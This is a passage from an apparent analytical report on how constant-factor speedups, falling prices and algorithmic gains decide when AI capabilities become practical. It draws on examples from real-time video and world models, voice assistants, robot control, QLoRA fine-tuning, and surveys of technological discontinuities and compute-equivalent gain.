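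Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 small language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each question. Training takes about 6ND operations, and k attempts take about 2Nk for each token of output. One formula predicts the model's error when it may make k attempts:

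L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where the other letters are constants. As k grows, the last term shrinks to nothing but the others remain. According to this formula, no number of attempts can make up for a model that is too small or has too little training.

Roberts and colleagues' other formula uses the repeated-tries calculation for questions of varying difficulty. In it, failures eventually fall as a power of the number of attempts, so enough attempts solve everything. The two formulas therefore have opposite implications for unlimited compute, but Roberts and colleagues draw nearly the same practical advice from both, which is to use a smaller model and train it for much longer than usual. The disagreement may never matter, because if a weak model's failures fall in proportion to k^(−0.05), where k is the number of attempts, halving them takes about a million times as many attempts.

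### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The thresholds so far depend partly on counting each task as solved or unsolved. Some researchers think this scoring makes progress look sudden. The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

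In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps mostly came from the choice of score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the test accepts only a perfect answer, the score is that probability to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
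| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can improve steadily while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted reported jumps using continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

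The survey questions the test used to identify jumps, which required the total improvement to be at least 100 times the median improvement from one model size to the next. If four successively larger models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the ratio is 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but the ratio is far below the required 100.

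Other researchers looked for jumps on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Like accuracy, both began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a small model produces. Because these breaks appear on continuous measures, all-or-nothing scoring explains some sudden abilities but not all.

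Jones's experiments with the game Hex are a counterexample. Playing strength, which Jones measured with a continuous rating, rose smoothly with training compute once a network had enough to play better than at random. Jones had thought there might be spikes where a network discovered some key idea, but found none. Hex has very simple rules, though, and other tasks may be different.

The threshold argument depends on whether the person using the result needs all of it. If the ten tokens are an account number, the right-hand column is the better measure because nine right digits are useless, whereas the left-hand column is better for ten holiday suggestions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that choosing a measure also involves deciding what it means to master a task. The company with the 30-hour job would have had nothing usable by its 24-hour deadline, however anyone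 scored the result.

A continuous measure is still useful for forecasting. Before April 2026, no model had completed AISI's long exercise, so counting only completed runs would have shown no progress. But the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens had risen from 1.7 to 9.8 in eighteen months, and the best attempt had reached 22 of 32. An evaluator who tracked steps would have had good reason to expect a completed run before long.

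## Deployed systems: prices, delays and memory limits

In a deployed product, users set the limit. A live video call doesn't work if the frames take longer to generate than to play, however good they look. Runway, a New York company that builds video models, offers animated characters that talk with users on these calls, and its engineers faced almost exactly the same problem as the company with the 30-hour job.

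*Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer et al., 2026) describes a model of about 57 billion parameters that draws a speaking character four frames at a time. To play at 24 frames per second, it must draw each group of four within 166.7 milliseconds. The original program took 240.9 milliseconds on four H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, so the picture and voice would have kept stalling. The engineers cut the time to 159.3 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.51. A speedup of 1.4 would have left it at 172 milliseconds, still too slow.

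The biggest saving came from the model's stored record of earlier frames. The program reprocessed the whole record 240 times for every four frames, which took 69.7 milliseconds, although most of the record had not changed. Even without that work, the program would have needed about 171 milliseconds, so the engineers also had to find several smaller savings.

The effect of the speedup is easy to isolate here because the model stayed the same and the engineers detected no loss of quality in the characters' lip movements. Over seven weeks of public use, 99.5% of sessions that lasted at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames per second.

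The speedup lowered the cost of each conversation, because the same chips could now serve twice as many, but it did not give users anything new. Runway had already launched the characters with the slower software by using eight H100s for each conversation, so more compute had been enough to make them usable.

A later improvement cut the time to 147.4 milliseconds, although the video was already fast enough on average. It made the service more dependable but did not make the characters answer sooner. In each of the five weeks before Runway switched it on, 7% to 23% of sessions averaged 24 frames per second or less, compared with 0.7% in the 15 days afterwards.

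### Scenes that a user can explore

A world model generates a scene frame by frame in response to a user's key presses, so it has to produce frames fast enough for play. The first version of Google DeepMind's world model, described in *Genie* (2024), produced about one frame per second. For *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) made their published examples with the full model. They could play a smaller, faster version in real time, but its pictures were worse.

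*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) let users walk through a generated world at 24 frames per second and change the weather or add objects by typing. The latest version, described on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, adds sound and characters that speak with the user.

| Model | Date | Speed | How long a scene lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | about 1 frame per second | 16 frames of memory |
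| Genie 2 | December 2024 | real time only at reduced quality | mostly 10 to 20 seconds, at most a minute |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 24 frames per second | a few minutes |
| Genie 4 | November 2026 | real time, rate not published | a few minutes |

Google DeepMind improved its Genie models before it widened access to them. It first gave Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the new model.

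Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3 Google DeepMind's first world model to allow real-time interaction, although the Genie 2 team had already played a smaller version of their model in real time. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* claims more narrowly that Genie 3 was the first to do this at 24 frames per second and 720p. The abrupt change was in the combination of speed and quality, since Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated* reports that Genie 2's pictures were 360p, with a quarter as many pixels as Genie 3's.

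It is unclear how much of that change came from a speedup. Google DeepMind's announcements do not include the number of chips or the time per frame, and the models' memory of places the user had left also improved. Without that improvement, a faster Genie 2 would still have lost most scenes from memory within a minute.

*WorldPlay* (December 2025) needed eight H800 data-centre chips to generate a 720p world at 24 frames per second. *ABot-World-0* (July 2026) describes a world model that runs in real time on one RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. The two models differ, so the comparison does not show an eightfold speedup for the same pictures, but it is a good example of how lower hardware requirements can give more people access to a capability.

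Some speedups are far too small to make a system usable. The model in *Beyond Pixel Histories* (2026) became three times as fast when its developers reduced the number of noise-removal steps, but it still took 886 milliseconds per frame, and its pictures got somewhat worse. Reaching even 20 frames per second would take a further speedup of about 18 times, so by this measure the model was still not playable.

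Two speedups may also be useful only together. *SonoAtlasWorld* (2026) describes a simulator in which a user moves a virtual ultrasound probe over a body. The simulator generates 12 frames at a time and has to finish each group in 200 milliseconds to keep up with a controller that sends 60 signals a second. The video model originally took 295.2 milliseconds per group and the program that draws the underlying anatomy took 305.7, for a total of about 601. Each took more than 200 milliseconds on its own, so speeding up only one of them would not have been enough.

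| What the engineers speed up | Time for 12 frames | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 601 ms | 20 |
| Video model only | 436 ms | 28 |
| Anatomy only | 311 ms | 39 |
| Both | 148 ms | 81 |

Neither improvement would have been enough alone. The simulator had to become three times as fast, but each part took about half the time, so by Amdahl's law speeding up only one could make it at most about twice as fast.

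The threshold also depends on what counts as real time. NVIDIA uses 30 frames per second for its driving simulator, while *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) aims for 20, or 50 milliseconds per frame. Its model needs about 35 milliseconds, so it would narrowly miss NVIDIA's standard, which allows about 33. The delay before the scene responds is a separate limit. According to *Solaris* (2026), software stops feeling interactive at a delay of around half a second. The ultrasound simulator produces 81 frames per second but takes about a quarter of a second to respond because it has to generate frames in groups.

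### Whether more chips could have met the deadline

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives direct evidence on when a constant-factor speedup makes a computation usable. OmniDreams generates what a car's cameras would see, so that developers can test self-driving software in simulated traffic. NVIDIA ran it on different numbers of its GB300 chips.

| Chips | Frames per second, one camera | Frames per second, four cameras |
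|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 12 |
| 2 | 78 | not reported |
| 4 | 100 | 48 |
| 8 | 103 | 74 |
| 16 | not reported | 105 |

With four cameras, a single chip would have needed a speedup of 2.5 to reach 30 frames per second. Four chips were fast enough without any speedup because each chip could take one camera.

With one camera, eight chips were only 1.5 times as fast as one. That did not matter to NVIDIA because one chip was already fast enough. If the single-camera model had run at 15 frames per second on one chip, and eight chips had helped by the same factor, it would have reached only 23 frames per second and missed the deadline. A twofold speedup would have met the deadline by raising the rate to 30.

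Chips that work on the same frame have to exchange data, and the share of time this takes depends on the job. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports that communication took 17% of the time when 16 chips simulated seven cameras, and 54% when 16 chips generated camera pictures and laser-scanner readings together.

*Live Avatar* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model that animates a talking face, ran at 5 frames per second on one chip and only 6 on four. Its developers got much more speed from the extra chips by assigning each one a single step of noise removal. Each chip passes its result to the next, so several groups of frames are in progress at once.

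An assembly line produces frames more often, but each frame still has to pass through every stage. Similarly, if the company with the 30-hour job started two machines on alternate days, each job would still take 30 hours. When Agarwal and colleagues ran Live Avatar on four H100s, it reached 21.3 frames per second, but the matching pictures appeared 1.43 seconds after the sound arrived. The delay in Runway's own system was 0.29 seconds.

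A published frame rate may not reflect this delay. *StreamDiffusionV2* (2025), another assembly-line system, reports 58 frames per second for a 14-billion-parameter model on four chips. Agarwal and colleagues got almost the same rate, 57, when the model used a single noise-removal step. With the four steps that Runway uses, the rate fell to 30 and the estimated delay rose from 0.34 to 2.18 seconds. Runway was testing possible competitors and did not compare picture quality, so these results don't show which system is better overall.

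### Spoken conversation

In conversation, people take an average of about 0.21 seconds to start answering after the other person stops. Early voice assistants built on language models were much slower. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that ChatGPT's voice mode had taken an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, and that its new model, GPT-4o, took 0.32 seconds.

GPT-4o cut voice mode's response time from 5.4 seconds to 0.32, a factor of 17, by replacing three models with one. The old system ran them in sequence, one to turn speech into text, one to write an answer and one to read it aloud. GPT-4o could also detect tone of voice and laughter, which the old system lost when it turned speech into text. A faster version of the old system would still have missed them.

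Many current systems still respond far more slowly than people. Agarwal and colleagues cite tests in which Moshi, a research model that listens and speaks at the same time, responded in 0.27 seconds and a commercial voice agent in 1.30 seconds. Runway's characters take a median of 2.13 seconds, about ten times as long as a person. The separate voice agent that generates the reply accounts for 1.42 seconds of that, and Runway's video system for 0.49. Without the video system's delay, the pause would still be about 1.6 seconds.

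The time limit for a reply in conversation is much less exact than the time limit for generating a video frame. Two-second pauses make a conversation awkward but still possible, whereas video from a model that is 10% too slow keeps stopping. Faster replies should therefore improve voice assistants gradually, except in uses such as live interpreting or interrupting a speaker, where a late response may be useless. Runway still handles interruptions poorly, as its characters keep talking for about 0.8 seconds after the system detects that the user has cut in.

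### Robot control

A robot keeps moving while its model computes the next action, so a slow model bases its actions on outdated observations. In 2024, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues measured this effect with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They had trained it on recordings of a robot that received five commands per second.

One test compared three versions of a model that differed only in how many bits the computer used to store each parameter. On the graphics card tested, the 8-bit version needed less memory than the 16-bit version but ran more slowly, because the card had to convert the numbers during the computation.

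| Bits per parameter | Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.8 GB | 71.3% |
| 8 | 10.2 GB | 58.1% |
| 4 | 7.0 GB | 71.9% |

The 8-bit version could issue only 1.2 commands per second, while the 4-bit version could issue 3. Kim and colleagues attribute the 8-bit version's failures to its slowness, not its less exact parameters, which fits the 4-bit version's good result. The 2.5-fold difference in speed therefore changed the success rate by about 14 percentage points. The effect is real, but each success rate has a margin of about five points, and the slower robot still completed most of its tasks.

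More chips help a robot only if they shorten the time for each decision, and the robot may have to carry those chips or wait for a reply over a network. Developers have therefore looked for ways to do less work in sequence. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts the robot's actions and, optionally, the video that would follow them. The model starts predicting before it has finished processing the camera image, which shortens the chain of dependent steps. It also updates only selected parts of its record of the image and reuses earlier results for the rest, which reduces the total work but risks using slightly old information.

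### Fine-tuning a large model on one graphics card

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example to follow instructions or write in a company's style. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced QLoRA, a method that reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48.

The larger figure is about 12 bytes per parameter. Two hold the parameter, two hold the proposed change to it, and eight hold running averages that the training program uses to set the size of the change. An earlier method called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so nearly all of the last ten bytes become unnecessary. QLoRA also compresses the original parameters from 16 bits each to 4.

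| Method | Memory for a 65-billion-parameter model | 80-gigabyte cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | over 780 GB | 10 |
| LoRA with 16-bit parameters | 130 GB, plus working space | 2 |
| QLoRA | under 48 GB | 1 |

The sixteenfold saving in the first and last rows somewhat overstates what QLoRA added, because LoRA had been available since 2021. For someone who already knew about LoRA, QLoRA reduced the requirement from two large cards to one. That made little difference to a laboratory but was important for a person with a single card. Dettmers and colleagues also fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model in less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

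The best model in "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" had 65 billion parameters, took 24 hours to fine-tune on one graphics card, and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of test questions. Another language model did the grading, so the score is weak evidence that the two were that close. Organisations with ten cards could already have produced such a model, but now they could run ten experiments at once instead of one.

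Common software libraries now support 4-bit fine-tuning, so people routinely adapt models of around 30 billion parameters at home. Someone with one card can fine-tune a much larger model than in 2022, but the largest models have also grown and still don't fit on one card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so it needs at least seven 80-gigabyte cards.

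### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 per year. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest declines came in the last year of that period, so those rates may not have continued.

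Other studies give slower rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, cite an estimate that the price of a right answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a harder one. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but estimates that they halve only every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Du tracks the price of a class of model, which falls more slowly than the price of a fixed result because the models in each class improve. Today's mid-range models are much better than those of two years ago.

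These rates determine how long a buyer must wait for an affordable price. If a price falls by a factor of f each year and is currently r times too high, it reaches the buyer's limit after log r / log f years. The last column gives this wait for a buyer who can pay a tenth of the current price.

| What the estimate follows | Fall per year | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest score | 900 times | 4 months |
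| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on science questions | 40 times | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest score | 9 times | 13 months |
| Cost of a right answer, harder mathematics test | 3.23 times | 2 years |
| Du, economy models | 1.9 times | 3.7 years |
| Du, mid-range models | 1.6 times | 5.1 years |

When the price falls 40-fold per year, it falls by a factor of 1.5 every 40 days, so a 1.5-fold speedup lets a buyer afford a capability about 40 days earlier. At Du's rate for mid-range models, the same speedup makes the capability affordable about 11 months earlier.

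Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million, 8.6 times fewer. But OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and $4.40 for o4-mini, so the bill would have fallen by a factor of only 2.7, from about $189 to $70.

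Results from ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, show a much larger gap. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first ARC-AGI test at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 390 times cheaper.

The reply that more compute would suffice holds for this result, because OpenAI obtained it by spending more. Few customers could have paid $4,500 a question for everyday work, so they had to wait the year. But the second model was also more capable in other ways, and developers had had another year to train models on puzzles of this kind, so the 390-fold fall in price is not the effect of running one fixed method more cheaply.

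Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has depended on more expensive models. The price of matching last year's best result can fall quickly even as the price of getting this year's best result rises. A company that needs a fixed standard of work benefits from falling prices, but one that needs the best available model may have to pay more each year.

### Which tasks are worth automating

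Even when a firm can afford to automate a task, doing so may cost more than it saves. In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated how many visual tasks, such as inspecting products, US firms could profitably automate with computer vision. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate, and compared this cost with the wages it would save.

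"Beyond AI Exposure" found that vision tasks accounted for about 1.6% of wages outside farming, and that automation would be cost-effective for tasks making up only 23% of those wages. For the remaining tasks, a system could do the work, but people were cheaper.

One example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. Automating that work perfectly would save $14,400 a year, much less than a purpose-built vision system would cost.

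Suppose such a system costs $100,000 a year, whatever the size of the firm, and saves $2,880 per baker. Firms with at least 35 bakers would save money by using it. If the price halves, so would firms with at least 18. The small bakery has to wait until the price falls to about a seventh of its original level. Because bakeries differ in size, use across the industry grows gradually as the price falls.

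In the distribution model, suppose that 23% of tasks are already worth automating and that the ratio of cost to savings varies between tasks with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A speedup that cut all costs by a factor of 1.5 would then raise the share to roughly 29%, and a tenfold cut would raise it to roughly 60%. Svanberg and colleagues also expected slow change, calculating that automation would take decades if costs fell by 20% a year.

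The estimate depends heavily on the cost of building a separate system for each task. Many firms can share the cost of one system if a supplier sells it as a service, and a general model that understands images may need little or no special training. Cheaper access to such a model can make many tasks practical at once, as with the 40 reports that all depended on one job. But the bakery would still have to install cameras, connect them to the model and decide how to handle its mistakes, and a faster model would not reduce those costs.

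## Surveys of progress and estimates in equivalent compute

A case history can show that a speedup once made a computation practical, but not how often that happens. Surveys of many algorithms or technologies give a better idea of the frequency.

### Algorithms in textbooks

Sherry and Thompson took their 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and traced them through more than 1,137 research papers. A family consists of all the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grows more slowly with problem size. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first method.

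Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average because a later method replaced exponential growth in running time with much slower growth. For example, a program that tries every possible search tree to find the one with the fastest lookups takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth published a method that takes about n³ steps for n items, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about n log n.

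For many families, the amount of progress depends on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Replacing n² steps with n log₂ n, for instance, saves a factor of 100 when n is a thousand, 50,000 when n is a million and 33 million when n is a billion. For someone who always solves problems of the same size, an algorithm whose step count grows more slowly therefore gives a very large fixed speedup. Sherry and Thompson found that such gains are large but infrequent, whereas hardware improved smoothly. Someone whose computation was 1,000 times too slow might have waited decades for faster chips, or got the full speedup at once from a new algorithm.

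Sherry and Thompson's main results don't show how often a constant-factor speedup matters, because they deliberately left such speedups out. For 65% of the families, though, they could reconstruct the number of steps in the first and last methods, including constant multipliers, and the improvement was nearly the same as without the multipliers. Better growth laws therefore don't usually come with much larger multipliers, and galactic algorithms seem to be exceptions, at least among the methods whose steps they could count.

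### Jumps in technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden progress in technology generally. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record rises by two units a year until it reaches 600, then reaches 800 five years later. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

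One survey of progress examined 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and chess program ratings. It also assessed whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

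Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. The events include the first large Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. On average, these large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

Some of the ten fit the threshold argument well. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but the greater speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

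The size of that jump depended on how much faster than ships aeroplanes had become while their range was too short, not on how much the last improvement extended their range. A video model could produce a similar jump if its picture quality improved for years while it remained slightly too slow for live use. A small speedup would then make all the accumulated improvement available for live use at once.

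Intercontinental missiles also had a threshold. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Nuclear weapons have a threshold because they need a critical mass of material, but Grace also lists new physics and the enormous cost of the Manhattan Project as possible reasons for the jump from earlier explosives. Grace thinks the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, may have reached a record altitude mainly because nobody had previously wanted such a gun.

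Whether there is a jump can also depend on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for a message of 140 characters, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Jumps were most common in product features, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that came closer to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, had a jump of 100 years or more.

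Neither of the two AI trends jumped ahead by even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was a few years ahead of earlier progress in the ImageNet competition, but there were only two previous years to compare it with.

### How common the jumps are

These figures overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers started from about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some submitted in response to a cash reward. They describe the result as a loose upper bound, so the 32% of their trends with a large robust jump is not an estimate for technologies in general.

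In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how often technologies progress in sudden jumps. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was presumably not compiled with jumps in mind, and judged that 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big, or 24% of the list. If about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, 8% of the technologies had a large, robust jump.

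This sample is better, but the measurements are worse because Sempere mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia article. Sempere also suspects that someone interested in jumps will see too many of them. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study added that some items in the sample, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A broad field could easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare in any single technology.

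Another commenter doubted that the question was useful, because with enough hindsight people can find some measure on which almost any development was continuous. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other groups. For example, European ships improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. Similarly, a buyer who crosses a threshold on a smooth capability curve can experience a sudden change.

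Both surveys plot progress against time, so a sudden increase in spending looks the same as a sudden improvement in method. For this reason, commenters on Sempere's post disagreed about GPT-3. It had about ten times as many parameters as the largest language model announced a few months earlier, but some argued that OpenAI had just paid to go further along a predictable curve. To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure how much spending a better method replaces.

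### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculate it in four steps in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the improvement, keep the training compute at C, and measure the new performance, p*.
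3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 60% on a test, and a new method raises the score to 70% with the same compute. If the old method would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations to score 70%, the new method's gain is 5. Researchers then describe the developer's effective compute as 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the real compute multiplied by the gain. If the developer later trains with three times as many operations, its effective compute rises to 15 × 10²⁴, provided the gain is still 5 at the larger scale.

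The third step in this measure assumes that the old method could catch up with enough additional compute, and the result is how much it would need. The measure therefore expresses every advance as a multiplier on spending, whether or not anyone could have spent that much. Davidson and colleagues cite $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so a gain of 20 would correspond to a $1 billion training run.

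Researchers often know only a lower limit. Toolformer, a model in the review, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer's gain as more than 20. The true figure could be 25 or 25,000, or it might be that no amount of ordinary training would have been enough to match Toolformer.

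The gain from one improvement can also vary by task. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's examples and preferences, the gain was equivalent to over 3,900 times more training compute for following instructions and over 130 times more on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many others. The calculator in Toolformer helps with arithmetic, whereas 20 times more training usually helps with nearly every task.

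Researchers who count compute in operations miss some speedups completely. FlashAttention, for example, cut chip-hours on GPT-2 medium by a factor of 5.7 but slightly increased the number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts operations, so it leaves out FlashAttention, which it mentions as an important kind of progress.

It is also unclear whose compute to count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train. That is a more than 30-fold gain for someone who already has BERT, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

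Estimates of the overall rate of progress vary enormously because they depend on so many choices. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given result falls each year, ranging from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. The writer's best guess is a factor of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

### A gain that grows with scale

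Effective compute is simplest if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The new method's curve is then the old one shifted sideways on a graph of performance against the logarithm of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests whether this is true of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

Epoch AI reports that a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations predicted text as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as many. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the factor was 26, so the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain depends on the amount of training compute. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had estimated a single gain of about 7 by fitting a formula to the published results of 103 Transformers and 127 other models.

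The pattern follows from the curves in the experiments. In both cases, the model's error above its lowest achievable level falls as a power of training compute:

error = E + A / C^α.

The exponent α is about 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the Transformer's error, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, so it grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

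Extending this rule to the largest models, at 10²³ operations, gives a total gain over the LSTM of more than 20,000, with a few other improvements included. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so this figure depends on the curves keeping their shape for at least another five orders of magnitude. The rule multiplies the Transformer's gain by nearly 90 over that untested range alone. Even the factor of 26 involves some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to match the Transformer, more than any LSTM in the experiments used.

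A revised version of the study estimates the total gain by 2023 at 3,360, down from 6,930 in the original. It also reports that the total would range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger and the curve were held to the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and the effect matters for the more-compute reply. Someone with an LSTM could match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations by using about six times as much compute. To match one trained with 10²³, they would need more than 2 × 10²⁷ operations if the extrapolation is right. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the largest training runs in 2026 at around 10²⁶. An LSTM also has to process each text in order, so even with more chips, the training might not finish in a reasonable time.

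Yet the gain is this large only because developers also used more compute. Forethought compares two totals from the original version of the study. With the actual growth in compute, methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but the same methods would have been only 155 times as efficient if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. It makes little sense to credit the remaining factor of 138 to better methods or more compute alone, since developers needed both.

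The measured rate of progress even depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imagines a series of larger and larger Transformers of a type called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Compared with LSTMs, their gain grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stays at 2, so the rate of progress is zero, although the models are the same in both cases. (Forethought cites later estimates that this gain also grows with scale, to 7 at 10²² operations in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ in another.)

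Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper which found that removing poor-quality text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing.

### When no amount of compute is enough

The third step in calculating the gain can't be completed if the old method stops improving before it matches the new method's performance. Suppose the old method's error is 10% + 30%/√C, where C is compute in some convenient unit, and the new method's error is 30%/√C.

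| Error required | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| 11% | 900 | 7.4 | 121 |
| 10.1% | 90,000 | 8.8 | 10,200 |
| 10% | no amount is enough | 9 | undefined |

The new method's requirements differ by only 2% between the last two rows. The reply that more compute would suffice is correct for a user who can accept an error of 25%, and the extra compute needed is fairly small, but the reply is false for a user who needs an error of 10%.

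*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that if a network's error plateaus, catching up would take "infinite" compute, but its curves rule this out for LSTMs. The curves use the same lowest achievable error, E = 1.9, for every type of network, so an LSTM with enough compute always catches up. Separate fits for each type support this choice, giving values close to 1.9, but they come from small models, and a plateau might appear only at a larger scale.

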